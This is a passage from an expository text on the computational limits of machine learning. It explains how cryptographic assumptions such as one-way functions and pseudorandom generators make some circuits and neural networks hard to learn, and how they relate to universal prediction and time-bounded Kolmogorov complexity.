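Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, answers this for models of whole strings. Let D be the distribution of a pseudorandom generator's n-bit output when the seed is random, U the uniform distribution over n-bit strings, and μ the model's distribution. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* KL(D‖μ) is the average extra log loss, in bits, from forecasting with μ instead of D when the strings come from D. It is zero if μ equals D and positive otherwise. Training a neural network to predict text reduces this quantity, because the usual training loss equals it plus a constant.

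Fortnow makes three assumptions. First, an efficient circuit can compute the probability that the model μ gives to each next bit. The circuit may differ for each string length, as a network's weights would. Second, μ gives every n-bit string a probability of at least 2^−p(n), for some polynomial p. Third, μ fits the generator's output distribution D at least as well as the uniform distribution U does, meaning that KL(D‖μ) ≤ KL(D‖U). He proves that KL(U‖μ) must then be negligible, so the model is almost exactly uniform.

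Let f(x) be the model's log loss on the string x minus n, the loss of the uniform distribution. The average of f over coin flips is KL(U‖μ), which is never negative because no forecast of coin flips beats the uniform one. The average of f over the generator's output is KL(D‖μ) − KL(D‖U), which is zero or less by assumption. Because f is quick to compute and the minimum probability limits its size, the two averages can differ only negligibly. Otherwise a distinguisher could tell the generator from coin flips by computing the model's loss on a string and accepting with probability proportional to it. The average over coin flips is therefore at least zero and at most negligible.

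Suppose a model assigns 51 percent probability to one value of each bit and 49 percent to the other. On a million coin flips, its total loss is on average about 289 bits higher than that of the uniform forecast. If it predicted the generator's bits well enough to avoid this extra loss, its loss would distinguish the generator's output from coin flips, which no efficient algorithm can do. So its loss is also about 289 bits higher on the generator's output, and training would push it back toward even odds.

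The generator's true distribution D is far from the uniform distribution U. If different seeds give different outputs, KL(D‖U) equals the output length n minus the seed length, which is 999,872 bits for a million-bit output from a 128-bit seed. A predictor with unlimited time could compare every seed's output with the data and have a total loss of only 128 bits over the whole string. An efficient model has a loss of about a million bits, and that loss alone doesn't show that a lower one is possible.

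The assumption that the model can compute probabilities is essential. Given random seeds, the generator itself efficiently produces strings distributed exactly according to D, but it provides no way to compute how likely the next bit is. Fortnow argues that networks which predict the next token do compute such probabilities. Softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, also never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. Without the requirement of a minimum probability, we get the slightly weaker conclusion that μ and U differ negligibly in the probability they give to any set of strings.

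In the blog post *Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026), Fortnow compares this to how people treat a coin toss as random because the physics is too complicated to work out. He thinks trained models represent complicated behavior in general as chance. The theorem proves this only for the output of pseudorandom generators, which cryptographers designed to have no usable pattern. Most complicated data have some patterns that an efficient model can find.

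Fortnow's generator also uses a new seed for every string, whereas a cipher in use keeps the same key. With a fixed key, an excellent efficient model exists, since a network could store the key in its weights. Fortnow points out that no efficient learning process can find the best-fitting model in every such case. In his example, the data are pairs of encrypted blocks and their originals. A model that contains the key fits them perfectly, but learning that model from the pairs would break the cipher.

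The reduction from learner to distinguisher also applies to learners that forecast probabilities. On new labels from a random function, every forecast loses at least one bit per label on average. If an efficient learner lost noticeably less on new labels from a pseudorandom function, its loss could be used to distinguish the two functions, which no efficient algorithm can do. An efficient learner therefore can't do noticeably better than giving each new label a probability of about one half. Over a million new labels it loses about a million bits, while the Solomonoff mixture loses at most 5,128 bits.

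## How small a circuit or network can be and still be unlearnable

If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn every function that has a polynomial-size circuit. These circuits can carry out any efficient computation, including a whole cipher, but learning theorists mostly study much simpler functions. *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* examines which of the simplest functions are still hard to learn. Later work extended the hardness results to neural networks with only one or two hidden layers, the layers of neurons between input and output.

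### Simple functions that efficient algorithms learn

A *conjunction* outputs 1 exactly when certain input bits have required values, as in "bit 1 is 1 and bit 4 is 0". Servedio describes the standard way to learn one. The learner starts with a list of every possible requirement, two for each bit, and for each example with label 1, crosses out the requirements it violates. If 1100 has label 1, the learner crosses out "bit 1 is 0", "bit 2 is 0", "bit 3 is 1" and "bit 4 is 1". The true requirements always stay on the list, and the final list fits all the data.

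With 128 input bits there are 3^128 conjunctions, far more than the cipher's 2^128 keys. According to the PAC formula, about 14,500 examples are enough to learn a conjunction with an error of one percent, and a computer can process them almost immediately.

Efficient algorithms can also learn *halfspaces*. A halfspace multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold, so it is a single artificial neuron with an all-or-nothing output. Each labeled example gives a linear inequality that the weights must satisfy. Linear programming, a standard method for solving such systems, takes polynomial time to find weights that satisfy them all.

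Linial, Mansour and Nisan came closer to the limit. They studied circuits with polynomially many AND, OR and NOT gates in a fixed number of layers, and showed how to learn them from uniformly random inputs in *quasi-polynomial* time, meaning n raised to a power of log n. As Servedio explains, their algorithm writes bits as +1 and −1, which turns every function into a weighted sum of products of input bits. The majority of three bits, for example, is

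½x1 + ½x2 + ½x3 − ½x1x2x3.

Each product's coefficient is the average, over all inputs, of the function's output times that product, so a learner can estimate it from uniformly random examples. There are 2^n products, too many to estimate every coefficient. But Linial and colleagues proved that in these circuits the products of many bits contribute almost nothing, so the learner can estimate the coefficients of only the short products, add up those terms and take the sign of the total. In the majority example, dropping the three-bit product leaves ½(x1 + x2 + x3), which has the right sign on every input. For d layers and error ε, the algorithm takes n^O((log(n/ε))^d) steps.

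### Functions as hard to learn as RSA is to break

Kearns and Valiant took their hard-to-learn functions from public-key cryptography. In a system such as RSA, anyone can encrypt a message to Alice with a number she publishes, but only Alice can decrypt it.

Servedio describes a version of RSA, shown here with very small numbers. Alice picks the primes p = 5 and q = 11 and publishes their product, N = 55. To encrypt a message x, Bob computes the remainder of x³ after division by 55. The message 7 becomes 13, because 7³ = 343 = 6 × 55 + 13. Since Alice knows the primes, she can compute the decrypting exponent d = (2(p−1)(q−1) + 1)/3 = 27. She then recovers the message 7 as the remainder of 13^27 after division by 55. When the primes have a thousand bits, nobody knows an efficient way to decrypt without knowing the primes.

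Suppose an eavesdropper, Eve, tries to learn the decryption function from examples, each pairing an encrypted message with the original, such as 13 with 7. Eve can make as many of these pairs as she likes by choosing messages and encrypting them herself. If an efficient algorithm could learn to decrypt from such pairs, Eve could run it on pairs she made and break RSA.

Kearns and Valiant ask the learner to predict only the last bit of the message. An earlier theorem shows that anyone who can predict this bit noticeably better than chance can efficiently recover the whole message, so a learner that did this would break RSA.

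Raising a number to a very large power normally takes many multiplications in sequence, which requires a deep circuit. Kearns and Valiant avoided this by having each input list the encrypted message y and the remainders of y², y⁴, y⁸ and so on. For y = 13, the list is 13, 4, 16, 36, 31. Since 27 = 1 + 2 + 8 + 16, Alice can decrypt by multiplying 13, 4, 36 and 31 and taking the remainder, which is again 7. The list doesn't help Eve, because she can compute it from y herself. But a circuit that only has to multiply numbers from a list can be shallow enough to rewrite as a Boolean formula of polynomial size.

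Therefore, if RSA is secure, no efficient algorithm can learn polynomial-size formulas, even those that contain no NOT and use each variable at most once. Kearns and Valiant extend the result to finite automata, which read their input one symbol at a time and whose only memory is which of a limited number of states they are in. They also extend it to constant-depth threshold circuits, which are a simple kind of neural network because their gates are halfspaces.

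The inputs in these proofs are lists of powers of encrypted messages, which do not resemble ordinary data. In 1993, Kharitonov obtained similar results for uniformly random inputs with pseudorandom generators. He assumed that it is hard to factor *Blum integers*, products of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Under a stronger version of this assumption, he also showed that the quasi-polynomial running time of Linial and colleagues' algorithm is close to the best possible.

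Naor and Reingold later showed that circuits with only five layers of majority gates can compute pseudorandom functions if factoring Blum integers is hard. A majority gate outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1, so it is a halfspace with equal weights. Under the factoring assumption, no efficient learner can predict the outputs of these circuits noticeably better than chance, even if it chooses the inputs it learns from.

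Learning also remains hard in the public-key setting when the learner can choose inputs and request their labels. Such a learner is like an eavesdropper who can have messages of her choice decrypted, and cryptographers have built public-key systems that resist this attack. Angluin and Kharitonov used such a system in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* to show that formulas and constant-depth threshold circuits are still hard to learn with queries.

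### Representable, determined and findable

A function is *representable* by a network if some setting of the weights computes it, but a representable function may not be learnable. Suppose we toss a coin for each of the 2^20 possible 20-bit inputs and record the results in a table. A network with one hidden neuron per input, about a million, can reproduce the table exactly. But a learner that has seen half the entries can only guess the rest, even with unlimited time.

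The data *determine* a function if all the candidate functions that fit them are the same or nearly the same. A single example determines the RSA decryption function, because Kearns and Valiant include the modulus N in every input and N has only one factorization. A constant-depth threshold circuit can represent the decryption function, but no efficient algorithm can find that function from the data unless RSA is insecure.

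A function is *findable* if an efficient algorithm can produce a good approximation of it from the data. Conjunctions are findable because a learner only has to cross out the requirements that the positive examples violate.

Kearns and Valiant show that a larger network makes suitable weights easier to find only once it is about as large as the data, when it can store the examples. Suppose a small constant-depth threshold circuit labeled the examples. Finding any threshold circuit that fits them is as hard as breaking RSA, even if the new circuit may be much larger than the original, provided that it stays well below the size of a large sample.

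### Networks with one or two hidden layers

An *intersection of halfspaces* outputs 1 only if each of several halfspaces does. In two dimensions, it marks out a region with straight sides. It is also a network with one hidden layer, whose output neuron computes the AND of the hidden neurons. Klivans and Sherstov showed that, if a standard problem about lattices is hard, no efficient algorithm can learn intersections of n^c halfspaces for any constant c > 0. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the problem is to find approximately the shortest step from one grid point to another. Their proof uses Regev's cryptosystem, which is secure if this problem is hard. Its decryption function is simple enough to turn into such an intersection.

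Tiegel's *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (2024) strengthened this to a lower bound of roughly n^(k/log k) steps for k halfspaces, up to k = √n. There may be little room for faster algorithms when k is large. *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin* (2026) gives an algorithm that nearly matches the known lower bounds for polynomially many halfspaces, if the examples lie at least a minimum distance from the boundaries.

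Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, needed far fewer halfspaces. They assume that *local* pseudorandom generators exist. Each output bit of such a generator depends on only k bits of the seed, and k stays fixed as the seed grows. In a design by Goldreich, a public random list assigns k seed positions to each output bit, and the same small rule computes every output bit from the seed bits at its assigned positions. One candidate rule takes the parity of some of the k bits and flips it if most of the others are 1.

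Such a generator becomes a learning problem if we treat each group of k positions as an input and the corresponding output bit as its label. A learner that could predict the labels of new groups would distinguish the generator's output from coin flips. Since each label depends on only k seed bits, we can write the labeling function as an OR of at most 2^k conditions, the same form as the three-condition rules described earlier. Defeating a learner that uses more examples requires a generator with a longer output, which may need a larger k. So no fixed number of conditions defeats every efficient learner, but any number that grows with n does, however slowly it grows.

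For this class, known algorithms reach almost exactly to the limit of efficient learning. Valiant's method for three conditions joined by OR also works for any fixed number q, in roughly n^q steps. Daniely and Vardi derive the same kind of hardness for intersections of halfspaces and for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. A *ReLU* neuron outputs its weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For intersections of halfspaces, known algorithms fall further short of the limit, since none efficiently learns the intersection of even two halfspaces on all input distributions.

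The input distributions in these results are still artificial, so theorists also study *Gaussian* inputs, whose coordinates are independent draws from a bell curve. Daniely and Vardi carried hardness over from bits to Gaussian inputs. They start with a hard function of bits, draw the size of each Gaussian coordinate at random, and let the bits decide the signs. A ReLU network can then recover the bits from the signs, except near zero, because its output cannot jump there. So an extra part of the network detects coordinates too close to zero and sets the output to 0. This check doesn't require knowing the hard function, so anyone can convert examples of that function into examples of the network. An efficient learner for the network would therefore also learn the original function.

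*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) refined this construction to need only two hidden layers. The proof assumes that *learning with rounding* is hard. In this problem, a solver sees random vectors and rounded values of their products with a secret vector. The theorem rules out efficient learners with an average squared error below one over some polynomial in the number of inputs, but an efficient learner might still find a rough approximation. For somewhat deeper networks, the paper shows that no efficient learner can reach a small constant error, even if it can request the network's output on any input.

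The known hardness results for networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs rely on noise in the labels. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (Song, Zadik and Bruna, 2021) shows that if certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can learn a single neuron that outputs the cosine of a weighted sum when the labels are slightly noisy. A layer of ReLU neurons can approximate a cosine with a zigzag line, so some ReLU networks with one hidden layer are also hard to learn.

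Their proof lets an adversary choose the noise, so learning might have been hard only because of the adversary. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves that learning is still hard when the noise is small and random.

Without noise, some networks of this kind are learnable. In 2022, Chen and colleagues listed as an open problem whether a polynomial-time algorithm could learn sums of ReLU neurons with positive output weights. *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (2026) reports such an algorithm.

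If the labels can be arbitrary, even a single halfspace is hard to learn. In *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, Huang and Juba (2026) prove that it is hard to do nearly as well as the best-fitting halfspace whose boundary passes through the origin. Their proof relies on the *learning with errors* assumption, which is like learning with rounding but uses random noise instead of rounding.

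The table gives the conditions of the main results. "Artificial" means the proof uses a distribution constructed for that proof, and a "noticeable edge" means beating guessing by at least one over some polynomial.

| Result | Functions | Problem assumed hard | Inputs | What no efficient learner can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Valiant | Formulas, finite automata, constant-depth threshold circuits | Inverting RSA or factoring Blum integers | Artificial | A noticeable edge |
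| Kharitonov | Constant-depth AND/OR/NOT circuits | Factoring Blum integers, even in some subexponential time | Uniform, queries allowed | PAC learning |
| Naor and Reingold | Five layers of majority gates | Factoring Blum integers | Uniform, queries allowed | A noticeable edge |
| Klivans and Sherstov | Intersections of n^c halfspaces | Approximating shortest lattice vectors | Artificial | A noticeable edge |
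| Daniely and Vardi | One hidden layer, slowly growing number of ReLU neurons | Breaking local pseudorandom generators | Artificial | Small squared error |
| Chen and colleagues | Two hidden layers, no noise | Learning with rounding | Gaussian | Squared error below one over a polynomial |
| Huang and Juba | One halfspace, arbitrary labels | Learning with errors | Gaussian | Nearly matching the best halfspace |

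### Hard classes and their typical members

A class is hard to learn if every efficient algorithm fails on some of its members. Suppose we combine the 3^128 conjunctions on 128 bits with the 2^128 functions of a good cipher. No efficient algorithm can learn the combined class, because it would have to learn the cipher. But fewer than one member in 10^22 is a cipher function, so a member picked at random is almost certainly a conjunction, which is easy to learn.

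The class of large networks is mixed in this way, since some weight settings compute ciphers and others compute conjunctions. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) likewise notes that its hardness theorems for gradient descent guarantee that a hard target exists, though most targets may be easy.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) notes that results based on cryptography provide a distribution of functions that are hard to learn on average, not just a single hard function. In the RSA proof, a random choice of primes almost always gives a hard function. But this distribution comes from generating random keys, and there is no reason to expect the functions behind ordinary data to resemble functions produced this way.

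Daniely and Vardi's *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (2020) is better evidence that hard networks may be common. It shows that most networks with weights drawn at random from any of several natural distributions are hard to learn, assuming that random logical formulas of a standard kind are hard to refute. However, the theorem requires the learner to succeed on every input distribution, including artificial ones, and networks that solve practical tasks may not resemble networks with random weights.

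*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, similarly concludes from Klivans and Sherstov's theorem that small threshold networks can contain cryptographically hard problems when nothing is assumed about the data. The theorem doesn't show that the networks used in practice are unlearnable. A theorem of this type also couldn't show that one particular function, such as the rule that separates photographs of dogs from photographs of cats, is hard for every algorithm. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) points out that, as with a single cipher key, any hardness result for one fixed function must depend on the algorithm and the model.

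How hard a function is to learn can also depend on how much of its computation the examples show. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) considers a halfspace that is applied many times, adding its output to its input at each step, before it gives a final answer. If the examples contain only the starting input and the final answer, learning is hard under standard cryptographic assumptions. If they also contain the intermediate steps, always produced in the same way, an efficient algorithm can learn the function.

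## One-way functions as the exact condition for the gap

Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, and the programs it considers include ones that run for trillions of years or never stop. Its advantage over efficient learners remains even if we discard every slow program, because a cipher is a fast program. Whether an efficient algorithm can match this restricted version of Solomonoff induction depends on whether one-way functions exist.

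### Limiting the running time

The *time-bounded universal distribution*, written Q^t, gives each string the probability that a universal machine prints it within t steps when its program is a sequence of coin tosses. Goldberg and colleagues credit the definition to a 1990 paper by the complexity theorists Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin. The machine can read at most t tosses in t steps, so a computer could work out Q^t exactly by trying all 2^t sequences of tosses.

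Suppose an s-bit program, possibly randomized, generates the data within the time limit. Like the unlimited mixture, Q^t gives any string at least about 2^−s times the probability that the program gives it. A predictor based on Q^t therefore has essentially the same guarantee as the mixture, an expected extra loss of at most about s bits over the whole sequence.

If encrypting a block takes a thousand steps, the 5,128-bit program for the cipher prints a million labels in about a billion steps. With any larger time limit, the program keeps its weight of about 2^−5,128, and the predictor still makes at most about 5,128 mistakes. Pseudorandom functions are quick to compute by definition, so a time limit that allows ordinary computation allows them too. Finding the key is slow, but the correct program already contains it.

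Jürgen Schmidhuber's *speed prior*, from 2002, lowers a program's weight as its running time grows instead of setting a fixed limit. In a variant that Filan, Leike and Hutter proposed in 2016, a program of L bits that prints the data in t steps has a weight of about 2^(−L)/t. Doubling the running time therefore halves the weight, as does adding one bit to the program. Levin had already combined length and running time in this way in a measure called *Kt*, the smallest value of L + log2 t among all programs that print a given string.

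For the cipher, the logarithm of a billion steps is about 30, so the limit on mistakes rises from 5,128 to 5,158. Schmidhuber's original version in effect counts the program's length twice, which roughly doubles the limit. The cipher counts as simple under both versions, because the speed prior penalizes the time a program takes to run, not the time a learner takes to find it. Filan and colleagues also proved that no algorithm computes either version in polynomial time.

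Drawing a random string from Q^t is easy, since we only have to toss coins and run the machine. Prediction is harder because it requires a random program that agrees with the data so far. The obvious method is to draw programs at random and discard those that disagree, but after 2,000 labels from the cipher, fewer than one random program in 2^1,000 would agree with all of them.

### The theorem of Impagliazzo and Levin

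Impagliazzo and Levin asked when a faster method exists. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) describes the task, called *universal extrapolation*. For any efficient program that makes random choices, an algorithm receives the beginning of the program's output and must sample a continuation with roughly the probabilities the program would give. The theorem states that this task can be done efficiently exactly when one-way functions do not exist.

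The program can be treated as a function from coin tosses to output, and it is quick to compute. If there are no one-way functions, an efficient algorithm can therefore usually find tosses that produce the observed beginning of the output. Running the program on those tosses gives a continuation, which makes extrapolation possible.

The continuation may not be typical, though. Suppose the program prints its tosses, and the output so far is 0110. Any tosses that begin 0110 fit, and an inverter that always fills in the rest with zeros would predict zeros forever, even though 0 and 1 are equally likely at each step. Impagliazzo and Luby proved in 1989 that if efficient algorithms can invert every candidate one-way function, efficient algorithms can also choose almost uniformly among all the inputs that fit. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (Chakraborty, Hulett and colleagues,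 2026) defines universal extrapolation as this kind of reverse sampling. Applied to the universal machine with a time limit, this sampling produces random programs that agree with the data, which is what a predictor based on Q^t needs.

Conversely, if one-way functions exist, then so do pseudorandom functions. A short program can pick a random key and print the function's labels for the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on. Once there are somewhat more labels than key bits, the labels almost always fit only one key, so a correct continuation must begin with the true next label. An efficient extrapolator would therefore predict the labels of a pseudorandom function, which no efficient algorithm can do.

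Hirahara and Nanashima report that the 1990 paper only alluded to the consequence for Solomonoff's theory, in its last section, without stating it exactly or proving it. They did both in 2023. In their setting, a program of fixed size generates a second program, such as a cipher with a random key, and the second program generates the data. One-way functions do not exist if and only if a single efficient algorithm predicts most data produced this way, whatever the first program is.

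The word "most" is needed because their algorithm can be slow on unusual sources. In the worst case, its running time grows exponentially with the source's *computational depth*, which is roughly the number of bits that a time limit adds to the length of the source's shortest description. A random 128-bit key has almost no depth, since even unlimited time doesn't shorten its description. But a source is deep if it contains a million-bit table that a short program can produce only after 2^100 steps. The source may run quickly with the table built in, yet a description of it that respects the time limit has to include the whole table. Its depth is close to a million, and the algorithm does no better on it than brute force. Such sources are rare in the 2023 setting, because short, efficient programs almost never produce deep strings.

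### The length of the shortest fast program

A learner that prefers simple hypotheses might try to measure simplicity by computing time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity. Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist exactly when this quantity is *mildly hard* to compute on average. This means that, for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm gives the wrong value on at least a 1/p(n) fraction of n-bit strings, for all large enough n. The result holds for every polynomial time limit of at least (1+ε)n steps, for any constant ε > 0.

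The hardness has to be mild because an algorithm can ignore its input and still be nearly right on most strings. For strings of a million bits, the answer "one million" is within about 20 bits of the truth for all but about one string in a million, by the counting argument given earlier. The hard part is recognizing the rare strings that have short programs. Liu and Pass show that, if one-way functions exist, this remains hard even when an estimate may be off by a fixed multiple of log n bits.

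To get a one-way function from the hardness of this problem, they use a function that takes a number ℓ and a string of bits. It runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t steps, then outputs ℓ and whatever the program printed. Anyone who could invert this function could find the complexity of a string z by trying to invert it on (1, z), then (2, z), and so on. The first ℓ that works is the length of the shortest program that prints z within t steps.

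An inverter may fail on some outputs, and the function's outputs are not uniformly random strings. But every n-bit string has a program of at most about n bits, so uniform sampling produces that string at most n times as often as the function does, up to a constant factor. An inverter that fails rarely enough on the function's outputs therefore also works for most random strings.

The proof in the other direction starts from a pseudorandom generator. Its outputs all have short, fast programs, which random strings almost never have, so an algorithm that always computed the complexity correctly would distinguish the two. But an algorithm that is right only on most strings might be wrong on every output of the generator. With a 128-bit seed and a million-bit output, the generator produces at most one in 2^999,872 of all million-bit strings.

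Liu and Pass solve this with a generator that lengthens its seed by only a constant multiple of log n bits and preserves nearly all of the seed's randomness. Its outputs are common enough that an algorithm with a sufficiently small error rate must be right on many of them, so the algorithm can be used to break the generator.

### Universal prediction in a world without ciphers

In 2025, Hirahara and Nanashima extended their prediction theorem from most sources to all efficient ones, including deep ones, under the stronger assumption that an efficient randomized algorithm can estimate the complexity of every string x. Given x and a time limit t, the algorithm must, with high probability, output an estimate that is at least the Kolmogorov complexity of x and at most its time-bounded complexity plus a term of order log n.

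If this assumption holds, pseudorandom generators cannot exist, because the estimates would be small for a generator's outputs and large for almost all sequences of coin flips. One-way functions therefore cannot exist either. The assumption would hold if P equaled NP, or even if every problem in NP were easy on random instances.

Under this assumption, one algorithm predicts every efficient source. Suppose an unknown program of s bits prints m observations of n bits each within t steps. With probability at least 1−δ, the algorithm must output, at a randomly chosen position in the sequence, a distribution for the next observation that is within ε of the true one. Distance here is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event.

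Hirahara and Nanashima give two versions of the theorem, which trade data against running time:

| Predictor | Observations needed, up to constant and logarithmic factors | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Fully polynomial | s × n²/(ε⁶δ⁵) | Polynomial in t |
| Told the number of observations in advance | s/(ε²δ) | t raised to a power of order 1/δ |
| Lower bound for any universal predictor | s/ε² + s/δ | Unlimited |

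For a source of 5,128 bits that prints single bits, with ε and δ both at ten percent, the lower bound is about 560,000 observations. The predictor given the number of observations needs about five million, and the fully polynomial one needs about 5 × 10^14. These figures leave out the constants, so only their relative sizes mean much. If δ stays fixed, the predictor given the number of observations runs in polynomial time and needs only a constant factor more data than a learner with unlimited time. In a world where this assumption held, the computational gap would almost disappear.

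### Sources that compress block by block

Hirahara and Nanashima also characterized the sources whose next bit an efficient algorithm can predict, and their theorem requires no cryptographic assumption.

A source produces a sequence of N bits, which is divided into blocks of n bits, where n stays fixed as N grows. For each block, the universal machine receives all the earlier blocks and runs on coin tosses, with a time limit polynomial in the length of those earlier blocks. If it prints the block with probability q, the block's code length is log2(1/q) bits. *Prequential compression* means that the expected total code length exceeds the source's entropy by at most εN bits. The entropy is the lowest average log loss any forecaster can achieve, and a forecaster that knows the source achieves it.

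According to the theorem, a source can be compressed in this way for every fixed ε, with a suitable block length and polynomial time limit, exactly when efficient algorithms can predict it for every fixed ε. An algorithm predicts the source if it assigns the next bit a probability within ε of the true one. It may fail to do so with probability at most ε over the position and the data.

A source that repeats a secret random pattern of 1,000 bits compresses well. Once the pattern has appeared, a program can print each new block by copying from 1,000 places back. If that program takes 100 bits and each block has 10,000 bits, the code length is one percent of the block length.

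With a cipher's labels, by contrast, the whole string has a description of 5,128 bits, but a program for a single block must either contain the key or work it out from the earlier blocks, which takes too long. If the key is longer than the block, a program that contains the key is longer than the block itself. In the theorem, block length stays fixed while keys grow, so eventually the key is always longer. Each block then needs a description about as long as the block, and the total is close to N, although the source's entropy is at most the length of the key. Solomonoff induction avoids this because it counts the key's bits only once.

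The proof that compression makes prediction possible depends on treating old and recent data differently. The predictor gives every program the completed blocks as background information. It then draws random programs and keeps only those whose output matches the part of the current block seen so far. If ten bits of the block have appeared, at least one program in a thousand matches, up to a constant factor, so the search is short. If the programs had to reproduce the entire history, almost none would match.

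For the converse, Hirahara and Nanashima use arithmetic coding, a standard compression method that encodes a bit in about log2(1/p) bits if the predictor gave it probability p. An accurate predictor therefore yields short codes. They connect this to an experiment by Blier and Ollivier, who found in 2018 that deep learning models compress their training data very well when each prediction uses only earlier data. The theorem suggests that this property is not specific to neural networks, since any efficient and accurate predictor must have it.

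The theorem also provides a family of predictors that anyone could program today. If some efficient algorithm can predict a source to a given constant accuracy, a member of this family can too, although its design uses no knowledge of the source. The family predicts every efficient source with a short description if complexity is easy to estimate, but like every efficient predictor, it fails on ciphers if they are secure.

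Hirahara and Nanashima concede that the method may be too slow to be practical, because the universal machine introduces a large constant factor. Suppose the shortest program that predicts a source well takes 800 bits, about as much as a hundred characters of text. Blocks must be at least 8,000 bits long for the program's length to be no more than ten percent of a block. The predictor would need on the order of 2^800 random draws to find this program by the end of a block. The number of draws doesn't grow with the length of the data, so the running time still counts as polynomial. Hirahara and Nanashima contrast this method with large language models, which work well in practice but may not be optimal in theory, and ask whether some algorithm could be both practical and theoretically optimal.

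The equivalence covers only predictions of constant accuracy about single bits or blocks of constant length. Whether it extends to blocks whose length grows with the data is an open problem.

### Learning labels and finding programs when ciphers are secure

If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm predicts every efficient source, but a learner may need to predict only the labels of the source's outputs. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. An unknown efficient process generates T inputs, which may depend on one another in complicated ways, and a fixed function from a known class labels them. The class must have a bounded *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination. The learner can call a subroutine that takes a set of labeled inputs and finds a function in the class that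 fits them, if one exists.

A single algorithm then works for every such process and every function in the class, and its share of mistakes tends to zero as T grows. It draws whole sequences of inputs from a variant of the time-bounded universal distribution, which is easy, but its running time grows exponentially with the VC dimension. It could avoid this growth by drawing continuations of the inputs it has seen, but Voitovych and colleagues point out that drawing such continuations is hard if one-way functions exist.

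The guarantee takes effect only with a very large number of samples. If the process has a description of s bits and the algorithm draws T² sample sequences, the bound on the algorithm's share of mistakes is roughly s divided by log2 T. For s = 5,128, the bound is below one only when T exceeds 2^5,128.

Threshold functions, which label a number 1 if it is above some cutoff, show why no efficient algorithm could do much better in general, even though the class has VC dimension one. A process with a built-in cipher key can use the cipher to generate the binary digits of a cutoff, and choose each input as the midpoint of the interval that still contains the cutoff. Each label then reveals one more digit of the cipher's output. If the cipher is secure, an efficient learner can do little better than guess until T is exponentially large in the key length.

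Some applications need an explicit program that generates the data. Levin's *universal search*, from 1973, runs all programs in parallel and gives shorter ones more time. It finds a program of L bits that runs in t steps after at most a constant times 2^L × t steps. Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, shows that if one-way functions exist, there is a family of sequences, each with a short and fast program, for which every polynomial-time method fails to find such a program in almost every case.

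Silva also proves a lower bound for searches that use only a score, such as how many symbols of the sequence a candidate program reproduces. This bound doesn't depend on cryptography. In one example, a program has k unknown settings that encode a hidden binary number, and every wrong combination scores zero. A search that uses only the score needs (2^k + 1)/2 attempts on average, or about 550 billion for 40 settings. A method that uses the data itself can calculate the hidden number from the first term of the output, with a few arithmetic operations per setting. The difficulty of finding a program therefore depends on what information the search can use, as well as on the program's length.

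Many sequences with short programs are not hard cases. Silva's system looked for programs that compress a sequence and correctly predict terms withheld from the search. It succeeded on 2,383 of 3,914 candidate sequences, and these successes covered 606 of the 2,095 distinct sequences. One success was the center column of Rule 30, a simple rule for updating a row of cells that produces chaotic patterns. A 74.5-bit program generates the column's first 500 bits. None of the integer sequences and cellular automata in the test set were chosen to conceal a key, so the success rate is not evidence against the hardness of ciphers.

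### Knowing the source and other open questions

A learner may be unable to predict labels even if it knows exactly how the data are generated. Goldberg and colleagues discuss *white-box learning*, in which the learner receives the code of a program that generates labeled examples. The learner can produce any number of examples but may still be unable to label a given input, just as an eavesdropper can encrypt messages with RSA but cannot decrypt them.

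Efficient algorithms can turn such code into predictions that are nearly as good as possible exactly when *auxiliary-input one-way functions* do not exist. These are families of functions indexed by a public string, and each efficient inverter has to fail only for some of the index strings. Assuming that they exist is weaker than assuming that ordinary one-way functions exist. Goldberg and colleagues leave open whether the equivalence also holds for learners that only have to match the best circuit of a fixed polynomial size.

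They also rank five learning tasks by difficulty. The hardest is universal extrapolation, and the easiest is predicting the labels of a randomly generated circuit slightly better than chance, on average. An efficient algorithm for any task yields efficient algorithms for all the easier ones. If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can do even the easiest. These tasks concern circuits of every kind, and nobody has shown that the learning algorithms used in practice can handle such a range, so their success doesn't conflict with secure cryptography.

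It is still unknown how each of the five tasks relates to the standard conjectures of complexity theory. It is also unknown whether an efficient way to estimate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity would make every problem in NP easy on random instances. If so, an algorithm that recognizes which strings have short, fast programs would also help with planning, scheduling and many other search problems. Goldberg and colleagues also ask whether a fully polynomial predictor could need only about s/(ε²δ) observations if complexity is easy to estimate.

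## What gradient descent can find

If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm, including gradient descent, can learn a pseudorandom function. Gradient descent also fails on some functions that other efficient algorithms learn quickly. The standard example is parity, which outputs 1 if a hidden set of input positions contains an odd number of ones.

### Parity and Gaussian elimination

A parity on n bits takes n bits to describe, one for each position to record whether it belongs to the hidden set. Each random example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates, so for 100-bit inputs, 120 examples are almost always enough to identify the right set among the 2^100 possible ones.

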